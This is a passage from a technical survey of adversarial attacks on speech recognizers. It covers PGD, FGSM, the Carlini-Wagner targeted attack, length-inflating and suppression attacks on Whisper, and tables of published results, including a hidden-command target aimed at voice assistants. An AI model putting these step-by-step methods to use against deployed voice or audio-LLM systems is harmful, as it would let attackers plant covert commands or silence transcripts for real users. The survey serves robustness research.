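Because PGD maximizes the loss, it favours the perturbation that changes one word over the one that changes all ten but has a lower loss. Cross-entropy strengthens this preference. The gradient of a token's loss with respect to that token's score is proportional in size to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. A token at 0.95 therefore contributes 0.05, and one at 0.0001 contributes almost 1. Other things being equal, the gradient favours further lowering the probability of words the recognizer already gets wrong over changing words it still gets right.

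The count in the table also assumes teacher forcing. When the model transcribes freely, one wrong word may cause a single substitution error or corrupt everything after it, and the loss has no term for either outcome. The loss also doesn't account for beam search. Olivier and Raj kept Whisper's default of five candidates when they measured error rates under attack.

Context can also protect the transcript. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) tested perturbations computed on CTC models against Whisper small. In all 12 configurations, the WER stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the 4% for clean speech. The paper suggests that Whisper's decoder can override damaged sound because it has learned what sentences usually look like, and that the encoder still has clean audio on both sides of the attacked three seconds. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it, and the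 attacks did not use Whisper's gradients. A white-box attack differentiates through the decoder too, so it can counteract the context as well as damage the sound.

An attacker can also attack without using a transcript. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), which attacks language models that accept speech, pushes the model's internal representation of x + δ as far as possible from that of x. Olivier and Raj did the same to wav2vec 2.0 in 2022, using the squared distance as the loss in L∞ PGD. This loss needs a random start because it is at its minimum at δ = 0, where the two representations are identical. The gradient there is zero, so step 3 has no direction to follow.

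### Why one step falls short

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is L∞ PGD with a single step of size ε from δ = 0, so it needs only one gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues explained its success on images by arguing that neural networks are close to linear around a given input. If they were exactly linear there, the gradient at x would remain correct for every perturbation within the budget, and further steps would add nothing.

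Carlini and Wagner found in 2018 that a single gradient-sign step on speech lowers the loss for a chosen sentence, but not enough to make DeepSpeech output it. They plotted the CTC loss along two paths of equal length from a recording. One went straight to an adversarial example found by their own attack, and the other followed the sign of the gradient. The gradient path lowered the loss faster near the recording, but only the path to the adversarial example brought it below 10, where DeepSpeech output the chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the non-linear conversion of sound into spectral features and the many rounds of the recurrent network.

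Their plot concerns a targeted attack, but a single step can do a lot of damage in an untargeted one. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, compared FGSM with a seven-step PGD on DeepSpeech 2, whose WER on clean speech was 10.9%. With a limit of 0.0001 on each sample, FGSM raised the WER to 14.5% and PGD to 15.2%. At 0.001, the WERs were 34.6% and 46.4%, and at 0.01, 77.9% and 97.5%. The gap widened as one would expect if the loss is nearly linear close to the recording and bends further out. At 0.001, which guarantees the example recording an SNR of at least 35.6 dB, one step added two thirds as many errors as seven steps did.

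Those seven steps were a weak version of PGD, and strictly they were not untargeted. Żelasko and colleagues gave both attacks a random phrase of about the right length and minimised the loss on that phrase. (Their printed formulas add the gradient instead of subtracting it, probably by mistake, since a longer attack built on the same equation did produce its target phrases.) The recognizers almost never output the phrases, so the WER measured against them stayed near 100%. The correct words still disappeared, and the researchers therefore treat the results as denial of service. The figures probably understate what an untargeted PGD attack of the same size would achieve, because aiming at one phrase uses part of the allowed perturbation to make particular wrong words likely, when any wrong words would do.

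### Steps, step size and restarts

PGD gives only a lower bound on a recognizer's vulnerability. If the worst perturbation it finds causes a WER of 20%, a better search might still find one that causes 60%. Two experiments at the same SNR can therefore give different error rates because one attacker searched more thoroughly.

The number of steps varies widely. Żelasko and colleagues used 7, *Sequential Randomized Smoothing* used 50, and Olivier and Raj used 100 in their comparison of recognizers and 200 in their study of Whisper. How far δ can move also depends on the step size. Żelasko and colleagues set it to a fifth of the limit ε, so a sample that starts at zero needs five of the seven steps to reach the limit. If the gradient changes sign after the third step, the sample ends at −0.2 ε, whereas a linear approximation would put it at the limit. In the Whisper study the step was a tenth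 of ε, so 200 steps add up to 20 ε. That is enough to cross the whole allowed range ten times, which leaves plenty of room to correct early mistakes.

More steps take more time. On Whisper medium, 200 steps took about two minutes for a typical recording, using one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. A hundred recordings would take more than three hours, which helps explain why the Whisper study attacked only 75. The four studies also differ in their models and recordings, so we can't tell from their error rates how much the extra steps contributed.

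Researchers have varied these settings more systematically in attacks on image models. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, report that iterative attacks are highly sensitive to the step size unless the attacker also uses restarts. A restart runs the whole attack again from a different random point and keeps the most damaging result. *WITCHcraft* instead draws the step size at random, which requires no extra computation. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeated each of its PGD attacks from three random starts. Success rates rose, but the ranking of the models did not change.

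Restarting the attack is useful only if each run starts from a random perturbation. Żelasko and colleagues started at δ = 0, as Nafez and colleagues do in the basic form of PGD they describe. From there, every run follows the same gradients to the same perturbation, apart from any randomness in the recognizer. A simple precaution is to double the number of steps on a few recordings. If the WER still rises, the published figure depends on the number of steps.

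### How label smoothing misled a weak attack

Żelasko and colleagues also attacked a Transformer encoder-decoder from the Espresso toolkit, and there PGD did less damage than FGSM. Both attacks had the same limit on the perturbation, so PGD could have used the one FGSM found, and a good search should have done at least as much damage.

The standard Espresso recipe trains with label smoothing. Without smoothing, the target probability of the correct token is 1. Label smoothing takes a small share α of that probability (this α is not the step size) and spreads it evenly over all K tokens in the vocabulary, so the correct token's target becomes 1 − α + α/K. To test whether smoothing explained the odd result, Żelasko and colleagues trained the same model without it. The table lists WERs for both versions, measured on 100 recordings.

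| Limit on each sample | FGSM, smoothing | FGSM, no smoothing | PGD, smoothing | PGD, no smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| 0.001 | 10.2% | 8.3% | 7.9% | 11.5% |
| 0.01 | 65.3% | 22.2% | 22.6% | 58.6% |
| 0.1 | 108.0% | 99.3% | 97.3% | 108.2% |

Label smoothing made the recognizer harder for this particular PGD to attack, but the experiment gives no reason to think it made the recognizer more robust. At a limit of 0.01, PGD produced a WER of 22.6% with label smoothing and 58.6% without. However, the FGSM columns show that a single step raised the smoothed model's WER to 65.3%, so its worst case at this limit is at least that bad. The worst case without smoothing is at least 58.6%.

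Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, had found the same pattern in image classifiers. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with an extreme smoothing share of 0.9. Under PGD with 20 steps, it classified 74.8% of the pictures correctly, more than two networks trained to resist attacks. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 67.2%. An attack that adjusts its step size automatically reduced it to 6.9%, and an attack with 20 restarts from calculated starting points reduced it to 0.15%. The two networks trained to resist attacks lost only a few percentage points under these stronger attacks.

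Their mathematical explanation starts from the margin, the gap between the network's raw score for the correct class and its score for another class. Ordinary training always rewards a larger margin. With smoothing, the loss is lowest at a finite one, which for equal margins works out at

m = ln[(1 − α + α/K) / (α/K)]

For ten classes this gives 4.5 at a share of 0.1 and 0.75 at a share of 0.9, close to the ranges that Fu and colleagues measured. A small margin alone should make the model easier to attack, so they also suggest that the points where the network changes its answer move further apart, and that the gradient near the original input often leads away from the closest one. Larger steps and new starting points help because they let the attack escape the wrong direction. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) also found that label smoothing can hide useful gradients and inflate the robustness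 measured with PGD.

This explanation is less certain for the recognizer. With a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and a share of 0.1, the formula gives a margin of 10.7, so smoothing restricts a recognizer much less than a ten-class image model. The speech result also comes from only one retrained model and a seven-step attack towards random phrases. PGD with many more steps and several restarts might close the gap, but the ablation does not include such an attack. Olivier and Raj raise a related doubt about encoder-decoder models in general, which resisted PGD better than CTC models in their comparison. They think the networks' depth may simply have made the gradients less useful.

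### Attacks on the length of the transcript

Plain PGD does not control the length of the transcript. An attacker who controls when an encoder-decoder model outputs its end token can make the transcript much longer or cut it short.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MORE*, set out to make Whisper's transcripts both wrong and very long. Long transcripts take more computing time and can slow down a live service. The attack keeps the sign steps and clipping of L∞ PGD but changes the loss after 50 steps. Until then, it is ordinary PGD on the correct transcript. In the new loss, one term lowers the probability of the end token at the last position and raises that of its closest rival. Another trains the perturbation towards a target made by removing the end token from the current transcript and repeating the text twice in a row. The attack builds a new doubled target every ten steps, so the target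 lengthens gradually. Gao and colleagues separate the two stages because the gradients for wrong words and for a late ending tend to interfere when added together.

On recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, at a reported average signal-to-noise ratio of 35 dB, Whisper large produced about 22 tokens per recording with or without PGD, and 301 under MORE. One attacked transcript repeats "and her voice" more than a hundred times. The WER on Whisper large was 53.7% under MORE and 33.3% under PGD, but on four smaller models the two attacks caused similar error rates.

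These WERs are not comparable with those from other studies because Gao and colleagues cut each transcript to the length of the reference before scoring it and cap the result at 100%. In one of their ablations, on a second dataset, an attack using only the doubling loss lengthened the average transcript from about 19 tokens to 270, yet the reported WER was only 7.0%, compared with 5.3% without an attack. The transcripts evidently began with the right words and then continued past them. An ordinary WER would count the extra words as insertions and exceed 1,000%.

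Suppression attacks instead try to make the recognizer end its transcript early. In 2024 Raina and colleagues trained a 0.64-second snippet of noise that silences Whisper when placed before a recording. The snippet makes the end token the most probable first token. In 2025 *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* relaxed this goal to partial suppression, which raises the average probability of the end token over the first few positions, so a few words may appear before the transcript stops. This easier goal may need quieter noise, and the paper suggests that a limit of about 0.00125 on each sample, half its starting limit, may be enough.

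The evidence for this is weak. In the paper's main comparison, partial suppression of Whisper small.en left 99.5% of transcripts empty, yet the average length was 123 tokens, about the same as without an attack. For both figures to be right, one or two of the 250 test transcripts would have to contain about 31,000 tokens between them. A second table lists 22.5% of transcripts as empty for the same model and type of attack. The paper also reports that training on small.en did not converge and that most results come from a single run.

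The snippet can also be reused on many recordings, unlike a PGD perturbation, so the attacker does not need to compute new noise for each one. It plays before the speech instead of underneath it, so no speech masks it and the usual SNR is a poor guide to how noticeable it is. At a limit of 0.005, the snippet's L2 norm is at most 0.51, and the formula gives an SNR of at least 33.5 dB for the example recording.

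## The targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, step by step

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the PGD problem around. Instead of the amount of noise, the attacker fixes the output, a sentence t, and searches for the quietest perturbation that produces it:

minimise the size of δ, subject to C(x + δ) = t

where C(x + δ) is the transcript after decoding. Every sample of x + δ must also stay within the range of the audio format.

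### Replacing the condition with a loss

Gradient descent cannot solve this problem directly. Carlini and Wagner wrote in the slides for their 2018 talk that "non-linear constraints are hard." This constraint, C(x + δ) = t, is either true or false, so, like the decoding step, it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. If the attacker wants "open the door", the condition is false whether the output is "it's time" or "it's tame".

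The solution comes from attacks on image classifiers. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) replaced the condition with a function that is zero or negative exactly when the classifier gives the target answer. This let them use gradient descent to minimise the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times the function.

For speech, Carlini and Wagner used the CTC loss on the target sentence, which meets only half of the requirement. A loss of zero means that the model assigns the target a probability of 1, so the output must be correct, but the output becomes correct long before the loss reaches zero. The threshold of 10 in their plot corresponds to a probability of only about 1 in 22,000 for the whole sentence, and every other sentence was evidently even less probable. An attack that keeps lowering the loss after the output is correct adds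 unnecessary noise.

The measure of size also needs replacing. Carlini and Wagner's ratio of peaks takes only the loudest sample of δ into account, and a penalty on that sample works badly with gradient descent. Suppose the two largest samples are 0.0050 and 0.0049. The penalty pushes down only the first, while the loss may push up the second, so after one step the values may be 0.0049 and 0.0050. The next step can swap them back, and the search can keep oscillating without making δ any quieter.

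The working form avoids this by penalising the squared L2 norm and putting a separate cap, τ, on the peak:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

Here ℓ is the loss on the target and dBₓ(δ) is the peak of δ relative to the peak of x. The squared norm pulls every sample of δ towards zero in proportion to its size, so no single sample dominates.

### The algorithm

1. Set δ to zero and the cap to a high value, at which the target is easy to reach.
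2. Run the recognizer on x + δ and compute the gradient of ‖δ‖₂² + c · ℓ with respect to the samples.
3. Take a step against the gradient, which lowers this sum.
4. Clip every sample of δ to the cap, and clip x + δ to the range of the audio format.
5. Decode x + δ. If the transcript matches t exactly, save the recording and lower the cap.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of iterations. Return the last saved recording, or report a failure if there is none.

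Lowering the cap clips the loudest samples of δ, so the recognizer may no longer output the target transcript. The next iterations have to recover the transcript with less noise, but they start from a perturbation that almost works. The attack repeats this until it can no longer reach the target under the current cap or runs out of iterations.

For step 3, Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a standard optimiser that sets the size of each sample's step from running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. Their learning rate was 10 on the 16-bit scale, or about 0.0003 on a scale from −1 to 1. Adam's first step moves every sample by about this amount in the direction that lowers the sum.

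A public copy of the code Carlini and Wagner released checks the transcript every ten iterations and multiplies the cap by 0.8 after each success, lowering it by 1.9 dB. If the perturbation's peak is already below the cap, the program lowers the cap to that peak before multiplying. According to a comment in the code, a factor closer to 1 gives a better result but takes longer. The published experiment used different code, according to the accompanying instructions, so the original schedule may have differed.

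Rounding to 16-bit samples can undo an attack that fits the waveform too exactly. Carlini and Wagner explain in their slides that they add some Gaussian noise while computing the perturbation so that it also works on slightly different waveforms.

### What the constant c does

The constant c weights the loss against the size of the noise δ, so a larger c allows more noise for the same reduction in loss. If c is zero, δ stays at zero, and if c is very large, the size of the noise has almost no effect on the optimization.

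For example, suppose there is a single sample, the loss is 10 − δ until it reaches zero, and the target appears when the loss falls to 4, at δ = 6. The attack minimises δ² + c · (10 − δ), which is smallest at δ = c/2 as long as c/2 is at most 10.

| c | δ at the minimum | Loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 6 | Failure |
| 12 | 6 | 4 | Success with the least noise |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | Success, but 4.4 dB louder than necessary |

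The best choice is therefore the smallest c that works. In their image experiments, Carlini and Wagner used binary search to find it, trying 20 values of c for each image and running 10,000 iterations for each value. In 70% of cases, the smallest working c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best they found, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

Lowering the cap can partly replace the search for c. If c is 20 in the toy case, the attack first settles at δ = 10. As the cap falls to 9, 8, 7 and 6, δ falls with it, and the attack still reaches the target until the cap drops below 6. A larger c than necessary, combined with a falling cap, therefore ends at the same perturbation as the ideal c. With thousands of samples the match is only approximate, because the cap limits the perturbation's peak and not its total energy.

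Researchers attach the constant c to different terms. Carlini and Wagner put it on the loss, as did Olivier and Raj in their comparison of seven recognizers. In their Whisper study, Olivier and Raj instead put it on the noise, as Szegedy and colleagues had in an early attack on images, and minimised ℓ + c · ‖δ‖₂². Raising c makes the noise louder in the first form and quieter in the second. Dividing the first form by c gives the second with a constant of 1/c, so a constant of 0.25 on the noise is equivalent to a constant of 4 on the loss.

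Even after this conversion, values of c are comparable only if the samples have the same scale and the loss is computed the same way, either as a sum over the sentence or as an average per token. Rescaling the samples from a range of −1 to 1 to 16-bit integers multiplies δ by 32,768 and ‖δ‖₂² by about a billion, so the constant on the loss has to grow by the same factor as ‖δ‖₂² to keep the same balance.

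### The 2018 experiment on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of sentences read aloud. For each recording they chose ten wrong transcripts at random, excluding any that were too long for the recording, and ran the attack for up to 5,000 iterations. All 1,000 attacks produced the exact target transcript.

At the mean distortion of −31 dB, the perturbation's peak is 2.8% of the recording's. The paper's abstract puts the similarity between the attacked recordings and the originals at over 99.9%, which seems to refer to power, since the square of 2.8% is 0.08%. The 95% interval for distortion spans 30 dB, a factor of about 32 in peak amplitude, so some successful perturbations were far louder than others.

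Part of the spread comes from the length of the target. Each extra character added about 0.1 dB to the perturbation, so a target 30 characters longer needs about 3 dB more, or 40% more peak amplitude. But longer recordings were easier to attack. The two effects roughly cancelled out, although Carlini and Wagner could not establish this with statistical significance.

### A loss that stops at success

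The CTC loss rewards the attack for improving characters that are already right. If the target is "ABCD" and the recognizer outputs "ABCX", only the last character has to change, but the CTC loss also falls when the "A" becomes more clearly an "A". These improvements add noise without changing the transcript.

Carlini and Wagner therefore designed a second loss that ignores characters once they have won. For each frame, it compares the score of the target symbol with the highest score of any other symbol:

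frame loss = max(highest rival score − target score, 0)

If the target symbol scores 2 in a frame and its best rival scores 5, the loss is 3, and the attack adjusts the audio to reduce that gap. Once the target symbol scores 7 against the rival's 5, the loss is zero and no longer drives changes to that frame.

The formula printed in the 2018 paper reverses the two scores, giving max(target score − highest rival score, 0). This equals zero in the first case and 2 in the second. Minimising it would leave wrong characters uncorrected and weaken the right ones. The paper's text describes the opposite behaviour, and the 2016 image paper prints the equivalent loss with the rival's score first, so this is almost certainly just a printing error. Anyone implementing the attack from the paper needs to swap the terms.

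Unlike the CTC loss, the new loss requires a specific alignment, which assigns a symbol to each frame. Trying every alignment of the target would take far too long, so the attack has two stages.

1. Run the first version of the attack with the CTC loss. From the successful recording, read off the most probable symbol in each frame. These symbols form an alignment of the target.
2. Keep this alignment fixed. Starting from the perturbation found in the first stage, minimise ‖δ‖₂² plus the sum of the frame losses, each multiplied by its own constant cᵢ, still under the cap.

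The separate constants are useful because some characters are harder to produce than others. A single c would have to be large enough for the hardest character, so the attack would add more noise than necessary for the easier ones.

The second stage lowered the mean distortion from −31 to −38 dB, more than halving the perturbation's peak amplitude. In the 2016 tests on images, the choice of loss changed the distortion by up to a factor of three. However, the 7 dB reduction here can't be attributed to the new loss alone, because the second stage also introduced the separate constants and continued to optimise a perturbation that already worked.

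The quieter recordings are reliable only under greedy decoding. With beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original sentence but did not match it exactly. To see how this can happen, suppose a recording has two frames, the target is an empty transcript, and the model gives the blank a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.4 in each frame. The blank is more likely in both frames, so the frame losses are zero and greedy decoding outputs the empty transcript. But the empty transcript has only one alignment, with a probability of 0.36, while the three alignments of "a" have a total probability of 0.64, so a beam search that sums over alignments outputs "a".

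The CTC loss protects against this because it sums over alignments in the same way. The second loss needs a smaller perturbation because it gives each character only the narrowest possible lead, but that lead may not hold under a different decoder. The 2016 image attack controls the same trade-off with a margin κ, the lead the target must reach before the loss stops falling. A larger margin requires a larger perturbation, and Carlini and Wagner used such high-confidence examples on speech when they wanted an attack to keep working after noise was added.

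### Fast speech, music and silence

DeepSpeech divides a second of audio into 50 frames and outputs at most one character per frame, so no attack can make it transcribe more than 50 characters a second. Carlini and Wagner reached this maximum, with a mean distortion of −18 dB. Only one alignment fits at this rate, with one character in every frame, so the attack can use the second loss without the first stage.

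A target at exactly this rate cannot contain double letters, because there is no frame left for the blank between them. Carlini and Wagner's slides include a clip that DeepSpeech transcribes before the attack as a sentence about people "staring quietly at the big table", and after it as the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* up to "the epoch of incredulity". Without punctuation, that passage has 164 characters. The two double letters in "foolishness" need a blank each, so the passage needs at least 166 frames, or 3.3 seconds.

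The attack also works on recordings without speech. Carlini and Wagner took five-second clips of classical music and made DeepSpeech transcribe them as sentences from Common Voice. This took 20,000 iterations, four times the earlier maximum. The mean distortion was −20 dB, 11 dB higher than for speech, which means that the perturbation's peak was about 3.5 times as high relative to the recording's. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless call the distortion only slightly larger than for speech.

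Silencing speech was much easier, and Carlini and Wagner could silence any phrase with a distortion below −45 dB. Setting the target to an empty transcript works, but the attack does slightly better if it accepts any mixture of blanks and spaces. The loss for each frame then compares the higher-scoring of these two symbols with the highest-scoring letter. The printed formula for this loss has the same reversed sign as the one for sentences.

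This result partly explains why long recordings are easier to attack. A long recording contains many sounds, so the attack can keep a sequence that nearly matches the target and silence the rest. In a short recording, the attack has to create new characters, which takes more noise. The same reasoning would explain the result for music, which has few speech sounds to keep.

The next table compares the distortions. Its last column converts each figure into the height of the perturbation's peak relative to the recording's.

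| Task on DeepSpeech | Mean distortion | Relative peak |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Chosen sentence, second loss, greedy decoding | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 12.6% |
| Chosen sentence in music | −20 dB | 10% |
| Silence | below −45 dB | below 0.6% |

To make a CTC model output no words, the attack has to make the blank or the space the highest-scoring symbol in every frame. The attack on Whisper in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* instead concentrates on the first few positions of the transcript.

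### Changes for Whisper

When Olivier and Raj tried the standard attack on Whisper in 2022, it had trouble producing their target sentence, "OK Google, browse to evil.com". They noticed that the first token was particularly hard to change and gave it extra weight. If ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on are the cross-entropy losses of the L tokens in the target, the modified loss is

[(1 + λ) · ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_L] / (L + λ)

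With λ = 0 this is the ordinary average. Olivier and Raj used λ = 1, which counts the first token twice. In a target of ten tokens, the first token's share of the total weight rises from 10% to 18%.

The paper does not explain why the first token is so hard to change, but teacher forcing is a likely reason. When the attack computes the loss for "browse", the decoder already has "OK Google" as context, which makes a command more plausible. The first token has no such context and has to outscore the word that the speaker actually said.

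The first token also matters more than its share of the average suggests. Suppose it has a probability of 0.10 and the other nine have 0.95 each. The average loss is then only 0.28, but the model will probably begin its transcript with a different word, and the other nine probabilities will no longer apply. Counting the first token twice raises the loss to 0.46 and makes correcting that token reduce the loss by more. Olivier and Raj report only results with the extra weight, so how much it helps is unknown.

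Their schedule for the cap is simple. It starts at 0.1 for each sample, on a scale from −1 to 1. Each time Whisper transcribes the target, the attack multiplies the cap by 0.7, up to eight times. If the perturbation shrinks in proportion to the cap, each cut raises the SNR by

20 · log₁₀(1 / 0.7) = 3.1 dB

Olivier and Raj put the average SNR at the starting cap at 15 dB. From there, the schedule runs as follows.

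| Number of cuts | Cap | Total gain | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 dB | 15 dB |
| 1 | 0.07 | 3.1 dB | 18.1 dB |
| 5 | 0.0168 | 15.5 dB | 30.5 dB |
| 8 | 0.0058 | 24.8 dB | 39.8 dB |

They give the final SNR as "up to 45dB", about 5 dB above the value in the table. The two figures are compatible because the starting value of 15 dB is an average, so a louder recording begins and ends at a higher SNR. The penalty on ‖δ‖₂² can also shrink the perturbation further than the cap requires.

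The penalty probably contributes less towards the end. For the 10-second example recording, a perturbation that filled the starting cap would have a squared norm of 1,600, far more than any plausible loss per token. At 35 dB the squared norm is only 0.18. The attack multiplied the squared norm by 0.25 for the two smallest model sizes and by 1 for the others, so by then the penalty is weak and most of the pressure to make the perturbation quieter has to come from the cap.

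The cap stops shrinking after eight cuts, even if the attack could still reach the target with less noise. The step size may also limit the attack. Olivier and Raj set Adam's learning rate to 0.01, which is a tenth of the starting cap but larger than the cap after seven cuts. Under the final cap, a single full step can move a sample almost from one edge of its allowed range to the other. Smaller steps and more cuts might find quieter perturbations, so the published SNRs reflect this schedule and may not be the limit for Whisper.

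### The noise level is a result

Because the starting cap is high and experimenters measure the SNR only afterward, an attack that reaches the target even once counts as a success unless they also require a minimum SNR. Readers can therefore learn little about a recognizer from a 100% success rate unless they also know how much noise the attack needed.

Attacks with similar success rates can differ widely in perturbation size. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) used the same objective, with c weighting the loss, to attack 12 recognizers trained on English audiobooks. They ran 4,000 iterations on each of 100 recordings. The attack produced the exact target for every recording on ten of the models, and for 99 and 92 recordings on the other two. The mean segmental SNR ranged from 13.3 dB on one model to 31.9 dB on another. Two models with 100%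 success differed by 15 dB, a factor of almost six in amplitude. These segmental SNRs are comparable with each other but not with the SNRs in the Whisper study.

The mean SNR can also mislead because it usually covers only the successful attacks. Suppose an attack succeeds on five recordings at 40, 38, 35, 28 and 12 dB. The success rate is 100% and the mean is 30.6 dB. If a weaker version fails on the two hardest recordings, the success rate drops to 60%, but the mean rises to 37.7 dB, so the weaker attack looks quieter. Counting only successes above a fixed SNR avoids this problem. With a minimum of 30 dB, both versions succeed on three of the five recordings.

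Olivier and Raj state such a rule for Whisper, counting an attack as successful only if its SNR exceeds 30 dB. On the schedule above, an average recording needs about five cuts to reach that level. But their results do not seem to follow the rule throughout. The successful attacks have a mean SNR of 29.5 dB on the multilingual medium model and 26.6 dB on the large one, which would be impossible if every attack exceeded 30 dB. If these means are right, the success rates for the two models include attacks that should have counted as failures.

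The objective can also use a different measure of noise. Some later versions of the attack replace the penalty on ‖δ‖₂² with one based on a model of human hearing, but keep the same loss on the target.

### Computing costs

The attack is slow because it needs many more iterations than PGD. On Whisper medium, 2,000 iterations took about 25 minutes for a typical recording, compared with two minutes for 200 steps of PGD. Each iteration took about 0.75 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for PGD, so nearly all of the difference comes from the number of iterations. The rest may come from checking the transcript at every step. In their comparison of seven recognizers, Olivier and Raj used 5,000 iterations, fifty times as many as for PGD.

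In 2018 Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour per recording on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, so the 1,000 attacks on DeepSpeech would have taken six weeks. They attacked ten recordings at once, which cut the time to a few minutes each, and then briefly adjusted each one individually. A binary search for c like the one they had used on images would have taken up to 20 times as long. On Whisper medium, the search would take more than eight hours per recording, which is a good practical reason to fix c and lower the cap instead.

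Because the attack is slow, Olivier and Raj ran it on only 17 recordings in the Whisper study. Each success therefore adds almost 6 percentage points to a model's success rate.

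## What the two attacks achieve on undefended recognizers

Published tests of PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack cover most common recognizer designs. Without a defence, all these designs make serious errors, often when the noise has only a hundredth of the amplitude of the speech. It is less clear which designs resist best, because their ranking differs between the two attacks and PGD fails to find many damaging perturbations.

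### Seven recognizers trained on the same audiobooks

Until 2022 most research on attacks tested only one or two models, so it was unclear how much a recognizer's design matters. Olivier and Raj attacked seven models trained on LibriSpeech. Two were encoder-decoder models. One had LSTM layers, which read the frames in order and carry a memory from each frame to the next, and the other had Transformer layers, which relate all the frames to one another directly. Two more were CTC models that used the same encoders without the decoders. The other three were versions of wav2vec 2.0, which learns first from speech without transcripts (self-supervised pretraining) and then from transcribed speech.

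Olivier and Raj ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 100 recordings. For each one, they used whichever of three possible target sentences was closest in length to the true transcript. They also tried a genetic attack, which uses no gradients. It keeps a population of perturbations, varies them at random and favours those that give the highest loss.

| Recognizer | WER, no attack | Carlini-Wagner: exact target | Carlini-Wagner: SNR | Carlini-Wagner: target WER | WER, genetic attack at 20 dB |
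|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 66% | 14 dB | 17.0% | 25.5% |
| LSTM, CTC | 6.2% | 91% | 23 dB | 4.6% | 24.3% |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 100% | 37 dB | 0% | 21.6% |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.9% | 100% | 40 dB | 0% | 20.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours of transcripts | 6.3% | 100% | 35 dB | 0% | 13.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.5% | 100% | 35 dB | 0% | 16.6% |
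| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 2.9% | 100% | 32 dB | 0% | 11.1% |

The attack made the Transformer CTC model output every target using noise with a hundredth of the speech's amplitude. On the LSTM encoder-decoder, it needed noise with a fifth of the speech's amplitude and still failed on a third of the recordings, though the failures were often near misses. The average target WER was 17%, and successful attacks have a target WER of zero, so the failed attacks must have had about half of the target's words wrong on average.

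PGD caused more errors in the LSTM models than in the Transformers, although the LSTMs had resisted the Carlini-Wagner attack better. Encoder-decoder models held up better than CTC models under both attacks. The choice of norm made little difference to how the models ranked under PGD, except that the Transformer CTC model did better under L∞ limits than under L2 limits.

### Difficult gradients explain only part of the rankings

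Olivier and Raj suspect that encoder-decoder models did well against PGD because their depth makes the gradients less useful, so PGD may get stuck even though damaging noise exists. They think the Carlini-Wagner attack's perfect score on the Transformer encoder-decoder supports this, because they consider that attack's objective especially good at overcoming gradient problems.

That score is stronger evidence than they suggest. A successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack, because the attacker's sentence usually shares few words with the true transcript, which puts the WER near 100%. Such noise exists for all 100 recordings, at an average SNR of 37 dB. If PGD causes far fewer errors at that SNR or a lower one, its search has missed perturbations within its budget.

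The genetic attack's results support the same conclusion. Difficult gradients can't hinder this attack, and it added slightly more errors to the encoder-decoder models than to the same encoders with CTC: 20.5 points against 18.1 for the LSTMs, and 17.5 against 14.8 for the Transformers. Differences of two or three points on 100 recordings are weak evidence, but PGD had produced the opposite order.

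The gap between LSTMs and Transformers needs an explanation other than difficult gradients. If difficult gradients had protected the Transformers from PGD, they should also have hindered the Carlini-Wagner attack, which relies on gradients too and has to produce one exact sentence. Instead, that attack struggled on the LSTMs. The LSTMs were also easier to damage with the genetic attack, as they were with PGD. One possible explanation is that an LSTM's memory carries a disturbance from one frame into later ones, which helps an attacker who wants any errors but may hinder one who needs every word to be right. Olivier and Raj did not test this, and they say that the inconsistency deserves more study.

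### Whisper under random noise and under attack

Whisper was trained on about 680,000 hours of audio and is unusually robust to background noise. In a 2022 study, revised in 2023, Olivier and Raj tested whether this robustness also protects it from attacks. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on a SpeechBrain Transformer trained only on LibriSpeech. The next table gives WERs for both kinds of noise, followed by the results of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The suffix ".en" marks English-only models.

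| Model | No attack | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB | Exact target | Mean SNR, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% | 100% | 37 dB |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% | 82.3% | 36.6 dB |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% | 52.9% | 32.0 dB |
| Whisper small.en | 1.9% | 46.1% | 53.9% | 67.2% | 82.4% | 40.0 dB |
| Whisper medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% | 64.7% | 29.5 dB |
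| Whisper medium.en | 1.7% | 40.3% | 39.3% | 52.9% | 76.5% | 40.5 dB |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% | 82.4% | 26.6 dB |

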